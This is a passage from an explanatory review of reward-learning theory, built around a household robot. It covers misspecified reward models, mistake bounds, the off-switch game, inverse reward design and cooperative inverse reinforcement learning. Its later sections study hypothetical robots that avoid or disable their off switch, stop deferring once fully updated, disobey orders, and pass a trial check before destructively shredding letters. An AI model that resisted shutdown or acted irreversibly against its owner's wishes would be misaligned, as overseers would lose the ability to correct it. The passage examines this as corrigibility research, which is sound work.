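Suppose again that the owner wants her letters kept and files 88% of them in the drawer, but the robot's hypothesis space doesn't contain this reward function. It contains only two hypotheses. Under "surfaces only", she would use the drawer 27% of the time. Under "far side", she likes paper on the drawer's side of the room and would use the drawer 73% of the time. Each letter adds 0.76 nats on average in favour of "far side", so a robot that starts at even odds reaches about 4 million to 1 after twenty letters. A shredder stands next to the drawer, and under "far side" a letter in the shredder is worth exactly as much as a letter in the drawer. The robot may now shred a letter, and at these odds it has hardly any reason to ask her first.

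The robot could notice that something is wrong by checking how well its best candidate predicts. After 100 letters, "far side" predicts 73 in the drawer, but the owner has put about 88 there, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. But if the robot also lets the strength of the preference vary, it will settle on a two-point liking for the far side, predict 88%, and pass the check. It could then discover the mistake only by watching her choose between the drawer and the shredder, and the true reward function would still not be on its list.

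Errors in the model of the human can have the same effect. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors the standard models tolerate, again assuming unlimited data. A robot that assumes the owner is perfectly optimal tolerates none. A robot that assumes the Boltzmann model still finds her best policy when she follows some other rule, provided her best action is always her most likely one and she sometimes takes each of the others. If it must also rank all the other policies correctly, it can be wrong only about how decisive she is. This generalises the living-room case, where the robot underestimated her decisiveness and only learned more slowly as a result.

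An error about her discount factor, or about how the world works, is much worse. However small it is, it can put the inferred reward function about half the maximum distance from the true one. This matters in practice because all the standard models assume that people discount by a fixed factor, and a large behavioural literature suggests that they don't.

Skalse and Abate also show that slight inaccuracies in the observed behaviour can produce a reward function as far from the truth as possible. An owner who prefers the drawer by 0.02 points uses it 50.5% of the time, and one who prefers the bin by the same amount uses the drawer 49.5% of the time, so a difference of one percentage point reverses the inferred preference. The distance measure ignores how much is at stake, so it counts this as a maximal error even though a robot that gets the preference wrong would leave the owner only 0.02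 points worse off. Skalse and Abate also note that their proof relies on reward functions very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice.

### Taking a means for an end

Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this example to introduce a kind of misspecification, then constructs a case in which it leads to the worst possible result.

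The construction has three states: a common state with reward 0, a means with reward −1, and an end with a large reward M. At each step, the agent can leave the common state only with a small probability ε. From the means it can stay or move to the end, and after the end it returns to the common state.

In household terms, the owner can give a dinner party about once every fifteen days. She must first spend a day polishing silver, which she dislikes (−1 point), before a dinner she enjoys (20 points). With the values Marklund and colleagues use for illustration, M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full cycle takes 17 days on average and earns 19 points, or about 1.1 points a day. The worst policy is to start polishing and never stop, which loses 1 point a day.

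A robot might learn the wrong reward because people look ahead when they judge behaviour. In a common method of reward learning, a person picks the better of two short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that she judges each clip by the total reward within it. Marklund and colleagues assume that she also counts the value of the state in which the clip ends, meaning all the reward she can expect from there on. They prove that if the clips are single steps from a shared starting point and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the method learns this long-term value, up to a constant, and treats it as the reward.

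For the dinner parties, that gives an ordinary day a score of 0, a day of polishing 16.8 and a dinner 18.9. A robot that maximises this score can earn 2.1 points a day by holding dinners or 16.8 by polishing silver, so it polishes for ever. More comparisons only bring its estimates closer to these wrong numbers. With ε at 1/15, any dinner worth more than about 1.08 points leads to the same outcome.

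Even partial confusion can keep the robot polishing. With the same numbers, this happens when the learned reward is 87% true reward and 13% long-term value. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of long-term value, however small, the same happens if M is large enough and ε small enough.

These theorems about severe harm cover only the three-state example. Comparisons of longer clips produce a mixture of reward and long-term value, not long-term value alone. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and an unpleasant but useful state is easy to stay in, but they argue this from examples and leave a general theorem to later work. A learner that modelled the owner's foresight correctly would avoid this problem, though they doubt it could separate means from ends perfectly.

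### Feedback that misleads in a few cases

A human's answers may also be unreliable only in some situations. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a single-author preprint labelled a working paper, tries to count the queries needed in that case.

The learner meets situations at random and may ask which of two actions is better. In a share α of them, the answers lean away from 50:50 by an amount ε. Elsewhere they are coin tosses. There are two possible worlds, with opposite rewards in the affected situations, and γ is what the learner loses by acting on the wrong one. After n queries, in whichever world is worse for the learner, its expected loss is at least

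(γ/4)·exp(−n·α·κ), where κ = 4ε·artanh(2ε)

For small ε, κ is about 8ε². The product ακ replaces D as the information per observation. If one situation in a hundred is affected and the answers there split 55 to 45, the learner needs at least 16,000 queries before this bound falls to 1% of γ. With the same split but one situation in ten affected, it needs 1,600. With one situation in a hundred affected and a 60 to 40 split, it needs about 4,000.

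Gaikwad also gives the number of situations that is enough to reduce the loss to η if something flags the affected ones: (1/(2αε²))·log(γ/η). With the same 1% share, 55:45 split and 1% target, this is 92,000. The preprint counts all of these as queries, but in its procedure the learner asks only about the flagged situations, roughly 920 times.

The preprint presents its lower bound as an impossibility result, although the bound shrinks to zero as n grows. The stated set-up also doesn't match the proof. Suppose filing is right in one world and binning in the other. By the preprint's definition, the answers favour the better action 55% of the time in the first world and 45% of the time in the second. This means 55% of the answers favour filing in both worlds. The answers are statistically identical, so the learner cannot tell which world it is in, however many queries it makes.

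The proof instead assumes that the two worlds produce different answers, with 55% favouring filing in one and 45% in the other. The counts above make sense for this kind of feedback, which is weak but right more often than wrong. If the feedback may be systematically backwards, flagging the affected situations doesn't help either, unless the learner also knows which way the answers lean.

*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a different treatment of biased answers. The designer still assumes a noise model, but has the learner prepare for the worst pattern of answers within some distance ρ of it. The paper also warns that a bias can grow when the learner's own behaviour determines which comparisons people see. A larger ρ protects against more kinds of bias, but someone has to choose it, and they can't work out how large it should be from answers that look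 the same with and without a bias.

The count of four letters in the living room depended on choices of the same kind. Unless the robot assumes that the owner tends to do what she prefers, its odds will not change, whether it sees four letters or four million. It can test some of its assumptions, for example when it expects 73 letters in the drawer and finds 88. But if two sets of assumptions predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour cannot show which set is right, and the number of observations needed is finite only once somebody has chosen between them.

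## Theory: how many mistakes a learner makes on the way

A robot that must identify its owner's reward function before it acts may never act. Yet it could be useful to her much earlier, because the same action is often best under all the reward functions it can't tell apart. When the best action differs between them, the robot may choose wrongly, but it then learns something new from her correction. So we can count the robot's wrong actions instead of its observations. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) does this and proves a mistake bound, which is a limit on how many serious mistakes the agent makes over its whole life.

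### Proposals and corrections

The agent works for one person on a series of tasks. The reward in each task combines a task reward R, which the agent knows and which changes from task to task, with the person's own reward function θ*, which stays the same and which the agent doesn't know. In Amin and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, R rewards completing a parallel park, while θ* covers courtesy to other drivers, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. In the living room, R might give five points for a clear table today, while θ* covers how the owner feels about lost letters and broken vases.

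When a task arrives, the agent proposes a policy. The person compares it with the best policy under θ* + R. If the proposal falls short by no more than a tolerance ε, she accepts it and the agent learns nothing. If it falls short by more, that counts as one mistake, and she demonstrates what she would have done. The proof holds even if an adversary always picks the task on which the agent is most likely to make a mistake.

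Each policy has a list x of d numbers, the average amounts of each feature it produces. Its value is the weighted sum (θ* + R)·x. Every weight in θ* lies between −1 and 1, and the absolute values in x add up to at most 1. Without a task reward, the largest possible loss is therefore 2, and ε = 0.1 is a twentieth of that.

### Cutting down the candidates

The agent starts with every combination of weights between −1 and 1, which forms a cube in d dimensions. It encloses the cube in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and acts as if the centre c of the ellipsoid were the truth. Suppose it proposes a policy with features x and the person corrects it with x*. Two inequalities then hold:

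(θ* + R)·(x* − x) > ε, because the proposal was a mistake

(c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0, because x was the best available policy under c

Subtracting the second from the first removes R:

(θ* − c)·(x* − x) > ε

The true weights therefore lie on one side of a flat cut through c. The agent discards the half of the ellipsoid on the other side, draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left, and takes its centre as the new c. For example, if c gives kept letters a weight of zero and the two policies differ only in whether a letter is kept, the cut removes every candidate that gives kept letters a negative weight.

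Each cut reduces the ellipsoid's volume to at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) of what it was, by a standard result. With 10 features (d = 10), the guaranteed reduction is only 4.4%, because the new ellipsoid extends past the cut and includes most of the discarded half.

The set cannot shrink for ever, though. Any discarded candidate θ satisfies (θ − c)·(x* − x) < 0, and subtracting this from the last inequality gives (θ* − θ)·(x* − x) > ε. The absolute values in x* − x add up to at most 2, so θ must differ from θ* by more than ε/2 in at least one weight. Candidates closer than that survive every cut. Even if θ* sits in a corner of the starting cube, the survivors include a ball of radius ε/4. The cube itself fits into a ball of radius √d, so the logarithm of the volume can fall by at most d·ln(4√d/ε) in total. Each mistake uses up at least 1/(2(d+1)) of this, which gives

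number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d+1)·ln(4√d/ε)

The formula does not include the number of tasks or the number of policies available in each, so an agent that carries out a million tasks has the same limit as one that carries out two thousand.

### Fewer features or a better prior

Amin and colleagues don't work out any examples. We calculated the table's values for three feature counts, using their formula and, for the second row, their proof with a smaller starting cube.

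| Starting knowledge and tolerance | 3 features | 10 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight known to within 1, ε = 0.1 | 102 | 1,065 | 10,024 |
| Each weight known to within 0.1, ε = 0.1 | 46 | 558 | 5,742 |
| Each weight known to within 1, ε = 0.01 | 157 | 1,571 | 14,307 |

With 10 features, knowing every weight ten times more precisely at the start only about halves the limit on mistakes, while cutting the features to 3 divides it by ten. A designer with limited time should therefore first try to shorten the list of features, provided it still contains everything the person cares about.

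The limit also depends on how the features are scaled. If each of 10 features can reach 1 on its own, the agent has to divide them all by 10 to meet the condition on x. A tolerance of 0.1 on the original scale then becomes 0.01, and the limit rises from 1,065 to 1,571.

These guarantees cover the worst case and don't predict what would happen in a house. If the same task comes up every day, one correction is enough, because the agent can copy the demonstration from then on. But such an agent may never finish learning the reward function, because its daily task doesn't test the remaining candidates. The bound also doesn't limit when mistakes happen, so the last one may come after ten years without any. Amin and colleagues prove that once no possible task could cause another mistake, c is within ε of θ* in every weight. But a long run without mistakes doesn't show that the agent has reached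 this point, so the owner has to keep checking.

Some mistakes are unavoidable whatever the algorithm. Amin and colleagues draw the weights at random and let each task involve a single feature. The agent can do nothing, which is worth zero, or act, which is worth the hidden weight plus the task reward. When the task reward is zero, the agent has to guess whether the weight is positive. If it is, the adversary sets the task reward to −½ the next time, so the agent has to guess whether the weight exceeds ½. In each early pass through the d features, the agent makes about d/2 mistakes and the range of every weight halves. This continues until the ranges are about as small as ε, so the number of mistakes is at least of order d·log(1/ε). For 10 features and ε = 0.1, the proof guarantees only that the agent makes at least 5 mistakes on average, far below 1,065.

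### What an agent can learn by choosing its tasks

A task reward can reveal how strongly the owner prefers the drawer to the bin, even if she always chooses optimally. Suppose the robot adds 5 points for using the bin. She switches to the bin if the drawer is worth 1 point more to her, but stays with the drawer if it is worth 100 more.

Amin and colleagues show that two reward functions have the same best policies in every possible task if and only if they differ by a constant added to every state. Adding a constant doesn't change which policies are best because every policy gains the same amount. If two functions θ and θ′ differ in any other way, setting the task reward to −θ′ makes every state worth zero under θ′, so every policy is equally good. Under θ, some state is still worth more than another, so a person who can stay in the worse state or move to the better one should move.

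This reveals much more than one room can, but it requires the person to want the added points as much as her own and to pursue the total without error. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

An agent that can choose its tasks freely needs on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to identify θ* to within ε, regardless of the number of states. It gives one reference state a value of zero and builds a world in which the person can either stay in her current state or move to the reference state. She stays in state s if θ*(s) + R(s) is positive, so her choice shows whether θ*(s) is above or below −R(s). For the next task, the agent sets −R(s) to the middle of the remaining range. This determines θ*(s) for every state to within 0.0625 after four demonstrations and to within 0.001 after ten.

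Free choice helps partly because the agent can always ask the question that halves its uncertainty. The count is also low because each demonstration is a complete policy, so with 1,000 states it provides the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions at once. If the person answered for one state at a time, the total would again grow with d·log(1/ε). The agent makes no mistakes while learning, because only the person acts.

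To do this at home, the robot would have to put its owner into every state of the house, give her a way to leave each one for a neutral state, and attach bonuses she cared about. Villin and colleagues, whose agent picks environments from a list, point out that in practice only a fixed set is available. They see the best opportunities in settings such as driving simulators and robotics labs, since someone in a lab can easily change an object's weight or friction.

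Amin and colleagues also consider an agent that can set the task reward but not the environment. Their guarantee then requires on the order of d²·log(d/ε) tasks and available policies that differ in every combination of features. If all the policies leave the vase equally safe, the agent cannot learn how much the owner values it, whatever task reward it sets.

### Learning from single attempts

So far, the person has judged and demonstrated whole policies. A real owner sees the robot act one step at a time and responds with a single example. Amin and colleagues therefore give a second version in which she checks each action. An action counts as a mistake if, even with perfect behaviour afterwards, the result is more than ε worse than with the best action. She then takes over from the state in which the mistake happened, because if she restarted the task, she might never reach that state,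 and her example would not address the mistake.

Luck also affects each example. A letter tossed at the drawer may land on the floor even if tossing it was a good idea. The agent therefore collects a batch of corrections and averages them before it makes a cut. Until the batch is full, it keeps acting on the same estimate and may repeat mistakes the owner has just corrected. The total number of mistakes now grows with d²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of mistakes.

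For 10 states, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem's stated formula gives a batch of 34 mistakes, but the inequality in its proof requires about 310,000 per batch and more than 400 million in total (our calculation). The larger figures show how little the theorem guarantees once demonstrations are noisy, but they are not an estimate for a real robot.

### Closing the gap between d² and d

The ellipsoid method loses most of the benefit of each correction when it redraws the ellipsoid. An agent could instead keep exactly the candidates that remain and act on their centre of gravity. Grünbaum proved that any cut through the centre of gravity of a convex set leaves at least 37% of the volume on each side, in any number of dimensions. Each mistake then removes at least 37% of the candidates instead of 4.4%. Using this in the proof above gives a limit of about 2.2·d·ln(4/ε) mistakes, or 80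 for 10 features at ε = 0.1 (our calculation). This limit grows with d in the same way as the unavoidable minimum, so the two differ only by a constant factor. But computing a centre of gravity in many dimensions takes much more work.

Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, used such cuts for a map service that suggests a route and then sees which one the driver takes. They bound the total loss over T tasks, rather than the number of mistakes, and their bound is of order d·log T. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) explains that every loss above 1/T shrinks the volume by a constant factor.

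In one respect, a limit on total loss measures harm better than a limit on the number of mistakes. It includes small losses and counts large ones at their full size. With ε = 0.1, an agent that loses 0.09 on every task never makes a "mistake", but it loses its owner 90 points over 1,000 tasks.

Log T still grows slowly without end. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removes it, giving a limit of order d however long the agent works. An AI system found the proof, and the human authors checked it. The agent records how much it has learned about each combination of weights, and each correction moves its estimate far along unexplored combinations and only slightly along familiar ones. These records are permanent, so the method has to make them cautiously.

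*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent cancel a record once its estimate has moved far from where it was when it made that record. This reduces the limit on total loss to less than 13√d, where d is the number of features and the largest possible loss from one choice is 2. For 10 features, the total is at most about 40, equivalent to 20 worst-case choices over an unlimited number of tasks. No method can guarantee better than order √d, because an adversary can present the features one at a time, so that learning about one doesn't help the agent with the next.

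The number of mistakes can still be unlimited if even the smallest ones count, because the minimum, of order d·log(1/ε), grows without bound as ε approaches zero. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) proves a finite limit on the number of mistakes, however small, but only if some set of weights ranks the person's choice above every alternative by at least a fixed margin in every situation. Such a margin exists when the options consist of whole-number quantities and the person's best choice is always unique.

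The starting assumptions can still make a large difference to the limit on total loss. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*, considers an agent that is told at the start that the weights are non-negative and add up to one. If the person always chooses optimally, the limit grows with log(d+1) instead of √d. When the number of features d rises from 10 to 1,000, √d grows tenfold and log(d+1) less than threefold. To use this result, the designer has to know in advance whether the person likes or dislikes each feature, but not how strongly.

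### What the person has to do

All these limits depend on the person's corrections. Amin and colleagues ask her only to accept or reject each proposal and to give a demonstration when she rejects one. They say that a fault she never notices arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That works for questions of taste, but not for the owner who is pleased with a clear table because she doesn't know the agent threw away her letters. The agent makes no cut after an accepted proposal, so it may throw her letters away every week without adding to the count of mistakes.

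*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) extends the ellipsoid method to rewards that vary with the patient, and its main application is the treatment of sepsis. The method needs a physician who can recognise when a proposed treatment is worse than the best one. The recorded data are of little help to her, because the only outcome they include is whether the patient survived. The number of weights also rises quickly, because each patient attribute has a separate weight for every feature of the patient's condition. Five attributes and six features make 30 weights, for which the formula of Amin and colleagues allows about 10,000 mistakes.

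Cai and colleagues relax the requirement that the person choose optimally. She only has to choose at least as well as the agent, by her own standards. But their limit then applies to the agent's loss relative to what she actually did, so if she follows a bad recommendation, the loss counts as zero. Gollapudi and colleagues note a related problem for an agent that offers only one option, because a user who accepts it provides no useful feedback.

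In the ellipsoid method, a wrong demonstration can cause a lasting error. If the owner bins a letter by mistake while demonstrating, the cut may remove her true weights, and later corrections may not restore them. The method of Gupta and colleagues avoids this because it never rules out a candidate. Sakaue shows that if the owner's choices fall short of her best by D points in total, the limit on the agent's loss relative to those choices grows by a term proportional to d^(1/4)·√D. A hundredfold increase in D makes this term ten times as large. If she repeats the same error in every task, D keeps growing and the agent's total loss no longer has a fixed limit.

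In a related problem, the agent guesses a value and a person says whether the guess is too high or too low. Sakaue shows that the best achievable total error grows with 1/κ², where κ is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. If the person is right 75% of the time, κ is 0.5 and this factor is 4. If the person is right 55% of the time, κ is 0.1 and the factor is 100. The result assumes that the person's errors are independent, but errors caused by blind spots are not.

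The owner's reward function also has to stay fixed and be a weighted sum of features that the agent knows. If she stops caring about letters after years of corrections, the agent may already have discarded every candidate that matches her new values. If the agent has a single feature for all paper, no weight fits both newspapers and letters. In either case, the limit no longer applies, and the mistakes may never stop. The short feature list that reduced 1,065 mistakes to 102 can cause this problem if it leaves out something she cares about.

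Even when every assumption holds, the mistake bound counts a loss of 0.11 and a loss of 2 as one mistake each. If the owner reads each proposal before the robot carries it out, a limit of 102 means at most 102 interruptions. If she can only judge what the robot has already done, as in the version with single attempts, it means up to 102 harmful actions, and the first could start a fire. A limit on total loss doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that each task begins as if earlier mistakes had never happened.

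## Theory: how to act while the objective is still uncertain

A mistake bound limits how often a robot goes wrong over its life, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do today with a stack of old papers on its owner's desk. Shredding the stack would save her an evening's work, which is worth 10 points to her. The robot thinks there is a 10% probability that the stack contains something she still needs, in which case shredding it would lose her 50 points.

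The robot could take the action with the highest expected reward, or guard against the worst reward function it still considers possible. It could also ask the person it is learning from before it acts, or do nothing until it has finished learning.

### Asking first

Shredding is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward and cannot ask will shred the stack. If it asks, and she refuses whenever she needs the papers, she gains 10 points in 90% of cases and loses nothing in the rest. That averages 9 points, so asking is worth up to 5 points.

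Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed this choice. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce what it intends to do and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off scores zero. The robot wants to maximise her utility but is unsure what that is. If she always decides correctly by her own standards, waiting is never worse for the robot than its best alternative, and the advantage is

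value of asking = min(expected gain, expected harm)

The expected gain is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the expected harm is 0.1 × 50 = 5. A robot that would otherwise act avoids the expected harm by asking. A robot that would otherwise switch itself off gets the expected gain by asking, because the person it asks may tell it to go ahead.

This works only because her decision depends on what the action is worth to her. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never beat choosing the better of acting and staying off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explicitly states the assumption that the human knows the action's utility and the robot has only a belief about it. That assumption fails if the owner has forgotten that her passport is in the stack, in which case she will tell the robot to go ahead.

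### When a question no longer seems worth its cost

Questions also take up her time. Suppose each one costs 0.1 points.

| Probability of harm | Act without asking | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −20 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 9.94 | 9.89 | 0 |

At a probability of 0.001, asking prevents an expected harm of only 0.05 points, which is less than the penalty for asking. The robot therefore stops asking once the probability falls below 0.002, which is the correct decision if its numbers are right.

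But if the true probability is still 0.1, a robot that handles 1,000 stacks without asking will shred about 100 that she needed, though it expected to shred one. She gets 4 points per stack instead of 8.9.

The robot may instead be right about the probability and wrong about the loss. If the stack might hold the only copy of a will, and destroying it would mean a loss of 50,000 points, shredding without asking is worth about −40 on average, while asking is still worth 9.89. A robot that knew the real loss would keep asking until the probability of harm fell below 1 in 500,000. Starting from 10%, and learning 0.46 nats from each of her choices as in the earlier table, it would need about 24 observations to get there, whereas a robot that thinks the loss is 50 points would stop asking after about nine.

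The person's mistakes also reduce the value of asking her. Suppose she gives the wrong answer in a fixed share of cases, whatever is at stake. Ignoring the time and effort of asking, a question is worthwhile at a 0.1 probability of harm as long as she is wrong less than 36% of the time. At a probability of 0.001, the limit falls to 0.5%. The surer the robot is that its action is harmless, the less human error it takes to make it act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in a model where people err mostly when little is at stake. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. In their example, an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

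In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A designer could make it permanently less certain so that it keeps asking, but the extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness, and did so more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Guarding against the worst case

If nobody is there to ask, the robot can judge each action by the worst reward function it still thinks possible. Shredding then scores −50 and doing nothing scores zero, so the robot leaves the stack alone. Because this rule ignores probabilities, the robot would do the same even if the worst case had a probability of 0.001, giving up an average of 9.94 points per stack.

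The rule's choice also depends on which option is scored as zero. In the earlier example, binning a letter scores +1 if the owner doesn't care about letters and −100 if she does, while leaving it scores zero. The worst case for binning is −100, so the robot leaves the letter. If both options are instead scored relative to binning, binning always scores zero, and leaving the letter scores −1 if she doesn't care and +100 if she does. The worst case for leaving is now −1, so the robot bins the letter, although her preferences haven't changed. A robot that maximises expected reward makes the same choice either way, because changing the zero point shifts every option's expected reward by the same amount.

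In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) compare each plan with a fixed reference point. If the reference point is the starting state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If it is the robot's average behaviour in training, the robot falls back on what it did in training. The training reference point worked best in their tests, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test worlds.

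They also had to decide whether the worst case means one reward function for the whole plan or a separate one for each step. Choosing separately is more pessimistic, because the reward function can penalise grass at one step and dirt at the next. It was also much more robust in their tests, because the robot worked with a limited sample of reward functions, and a sample is more likely to include one that penalises lava than one that gets the worst case right for every type of terrain at once.

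### A stated reward as evidence

In the paper's main example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She prefers dirt paths to grass, and she tests the robot where the only terrain is dirt and grass. When the robot later encounters lava, her reward function gives lava no sensible score, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

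Inverse reward design treats the reward function Alice wrote as an observation about what she wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write a given reward function if the resulting behaviour in the training world is good by her true standards:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the stated one. It learns a lot about the designer's preference between grass and dirt, because a different preference would have required a different reward function. But any score for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot's uncertainty about lava stays as wide as its prior, and worst-case planning makes it avoid lava.

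Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the test map and was absent from training. The literal robot often crossed lava, while the inferring robot reliably avoided it in the simple versions. In a harder version, the robots received 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label. The inferring robot still did better than the literal one, but both did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, which made some lava squares look like the target.

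In the living room, the owner might write "one point for a clear table" on a day when the table holds only newspapers and mugs. A robot that remembers this will leave the first letter it finds there, but also a leaking milk carton, because neither was on the table when she wrote the instruction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the same limitation with a pot of gold, which their robot would avoid along with the lava. They expect the solution to be asking the designer follow-up questions, so the robot would again rely on asking. The method also needs a hypothesis space that contains a reasonable approximation to the true reward. If the robot described terrain by colour values alone, for example, a weighted sum of those values probably couldn't express Alice's preferences.

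### A human who knows that the robot is learning

An owner who knows that the robot is learning from her can also volunteer information. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for this by modelling the interaction as a game in which the human and robot share a reward, now often called an assistance game. The reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that only the human knows. If she wants coffee in the morning, the robot should learn to make it for her without coming to want coffee for itself.

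In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She can make two items, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she considers only her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 points. A robot that expects this behaviour, and started with a uniform prior, concludes that θ is below 0.5 and acts on the average, 0.25. It makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 points to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 points on her own output, but the robot infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 points.

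In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. The standard assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, that people simply do the task as well as they can, therefore doesn't hold for a cooperative human. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 random reward functions, a robot performed better after demonstrations chosen to teach it than after demonstrations that only maximised reward.

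*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows how little a robot may learn from a single action when the human isn't trying to teach it. Suppose the drawer is the only good place for a letter under her true goal, while the drawer and the table are equally good under a rival goal. If the robot starts at even odds between the two goals and sees her put the letter in the drawer, it can be only two-thirds sure of her true goal, even if she never makes a mistake.

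Teaching can also fail if the robot misunderstands it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two mismatched pairs. In the first, the human teaches, but the robot takes her actions at face value. In the second, the human just does the task, but the robot interprets her actions as teaching. The paper proves that the first pair does better in any game with shared rewards. A designer who doesn't know whether users will teach therefore has some reason to build a robot that takes their behaviour at face value.

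### When the robot's model is wrong

All these results assume that the robot starts with a sound model. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked whether a robot would still obey if a programmer had made an error in it. (CIRL is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.)

In his game, a safe action is worth 1 point. A risky one is worth 2 points half the time and −50 the other half, and only the human knows which it will be. In one robot out of ten, a sign error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54. That robot takes the risky action whatever she orders, so she loses 50 points in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game. She can never earn more than 2 points in a game, so on average she loses points whatever she does.

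An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. The faulty robot expects at least 2 points from carrying on and none from shutting down, so it ignores the switch. Similarly, if the robot in the stack-of-papers example scores the 50-point loss as a gain, it calculates that the expected harm is zero and that asking has no value. Carey found that a hard-coded shutdown response restores a positive average result of 0.9 points, but only if the robot can't avoid the state in which the switch works.

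A designer might give the robot a reward for shutting down equal to the reward it expected from continuing. Carey shows that a simple version of this is fragile. The robot accepts the switch if it would lose slightly more by avoiding it than it would gain. But if avoiding the switch brings even a slight net gain, for instance because the robot can reuse the switch's parts, it avoids the switch. He concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify separately, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

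Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) had already looked for ways to detect a wrong model in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. Their robot receives orders from a human, infers her reward function from them, and does what seems best under its estimate. If she sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is right, the robot can serve her better than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

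They then gave some simulated robots too few features and others too many. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often, and blind obedience could have served the human better. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still eventually reached the full advantage.

One test for missing features starts with a trial period in which the robot obeys ten orders. For each order, the robot works out which weights that order alone would suggest, then checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action under those weights. A robot with the right features should almost always have chosen the same action. If the robot would often have chosen differently, it keeps obeying after the trial. In simulations, this protected robots with missing features and did not make the others perform worse in the long run.

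Carey replied with a case that passes the test. Suppose the robot records filing a letter and shredding it as the same action, "clearing a letter away", and always shreds when it carries out that action. It correctly predicts all of the owner's choices during the trial period, then starts shredding letters. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply to this robot, because the theorem requires the robot's beliefs to be correct given the evidence. Carey accepts the theorem, but points out that an off switch is mainly needed when something else has already gone wrong.

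### Deference that runs out

A robot without programming errors may also stop deferring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The robot waits for its owner's decision because it can learn from it. Once it has learned everything it can from her, or can already predict that she will press the switch and why, it learns nothing new from the press. A robot that maximises expected reward will then act on its final estimate, even if she is trying to stop it.

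Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit at the end of the off-switch paper. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about her utility. If the robot has other sources, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replies that the prior has to be broad enough to include the human's true reward function. If the robot then learns that function, she loses nothing when it stops deferring to her. Experiments by Milli and colleagues, who also included Russell, support part of this reply, since extra features did far less damage than missing ones.

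A broader prior weakens the guarantee, however, because the upper bound Amin and colleagues prove on the learner's mistakes rises steeply with the number of features. A broad prior also doesn't settle whether a person's action reflects their values or a mistake.

That ambiguity also applies to the off switch. The owner may press it when the robot is about to harm her or, under Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, when it is about to help her. If the robot assigns both explanations equal probability, her veto is no more useful to it than the lightning strike. The off-switch game avoids this problem with the normative assumption that she is rational or nearly so.

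We think Russell's reply works only where a person's behaviour can reveal her values. Where it can't, a designer who wants the robot to stay correctable has to ensure this some other way, for example with Carey's separate module.

### Learning first and acting later

Passive watching is harmless, but in the stack-of-papers example, a robot that does nothing until it has finished learning gives up 8.9 points each time it could have asked and got a reliable answer. That may be a small loss for a system whose first mistake could be very serious.

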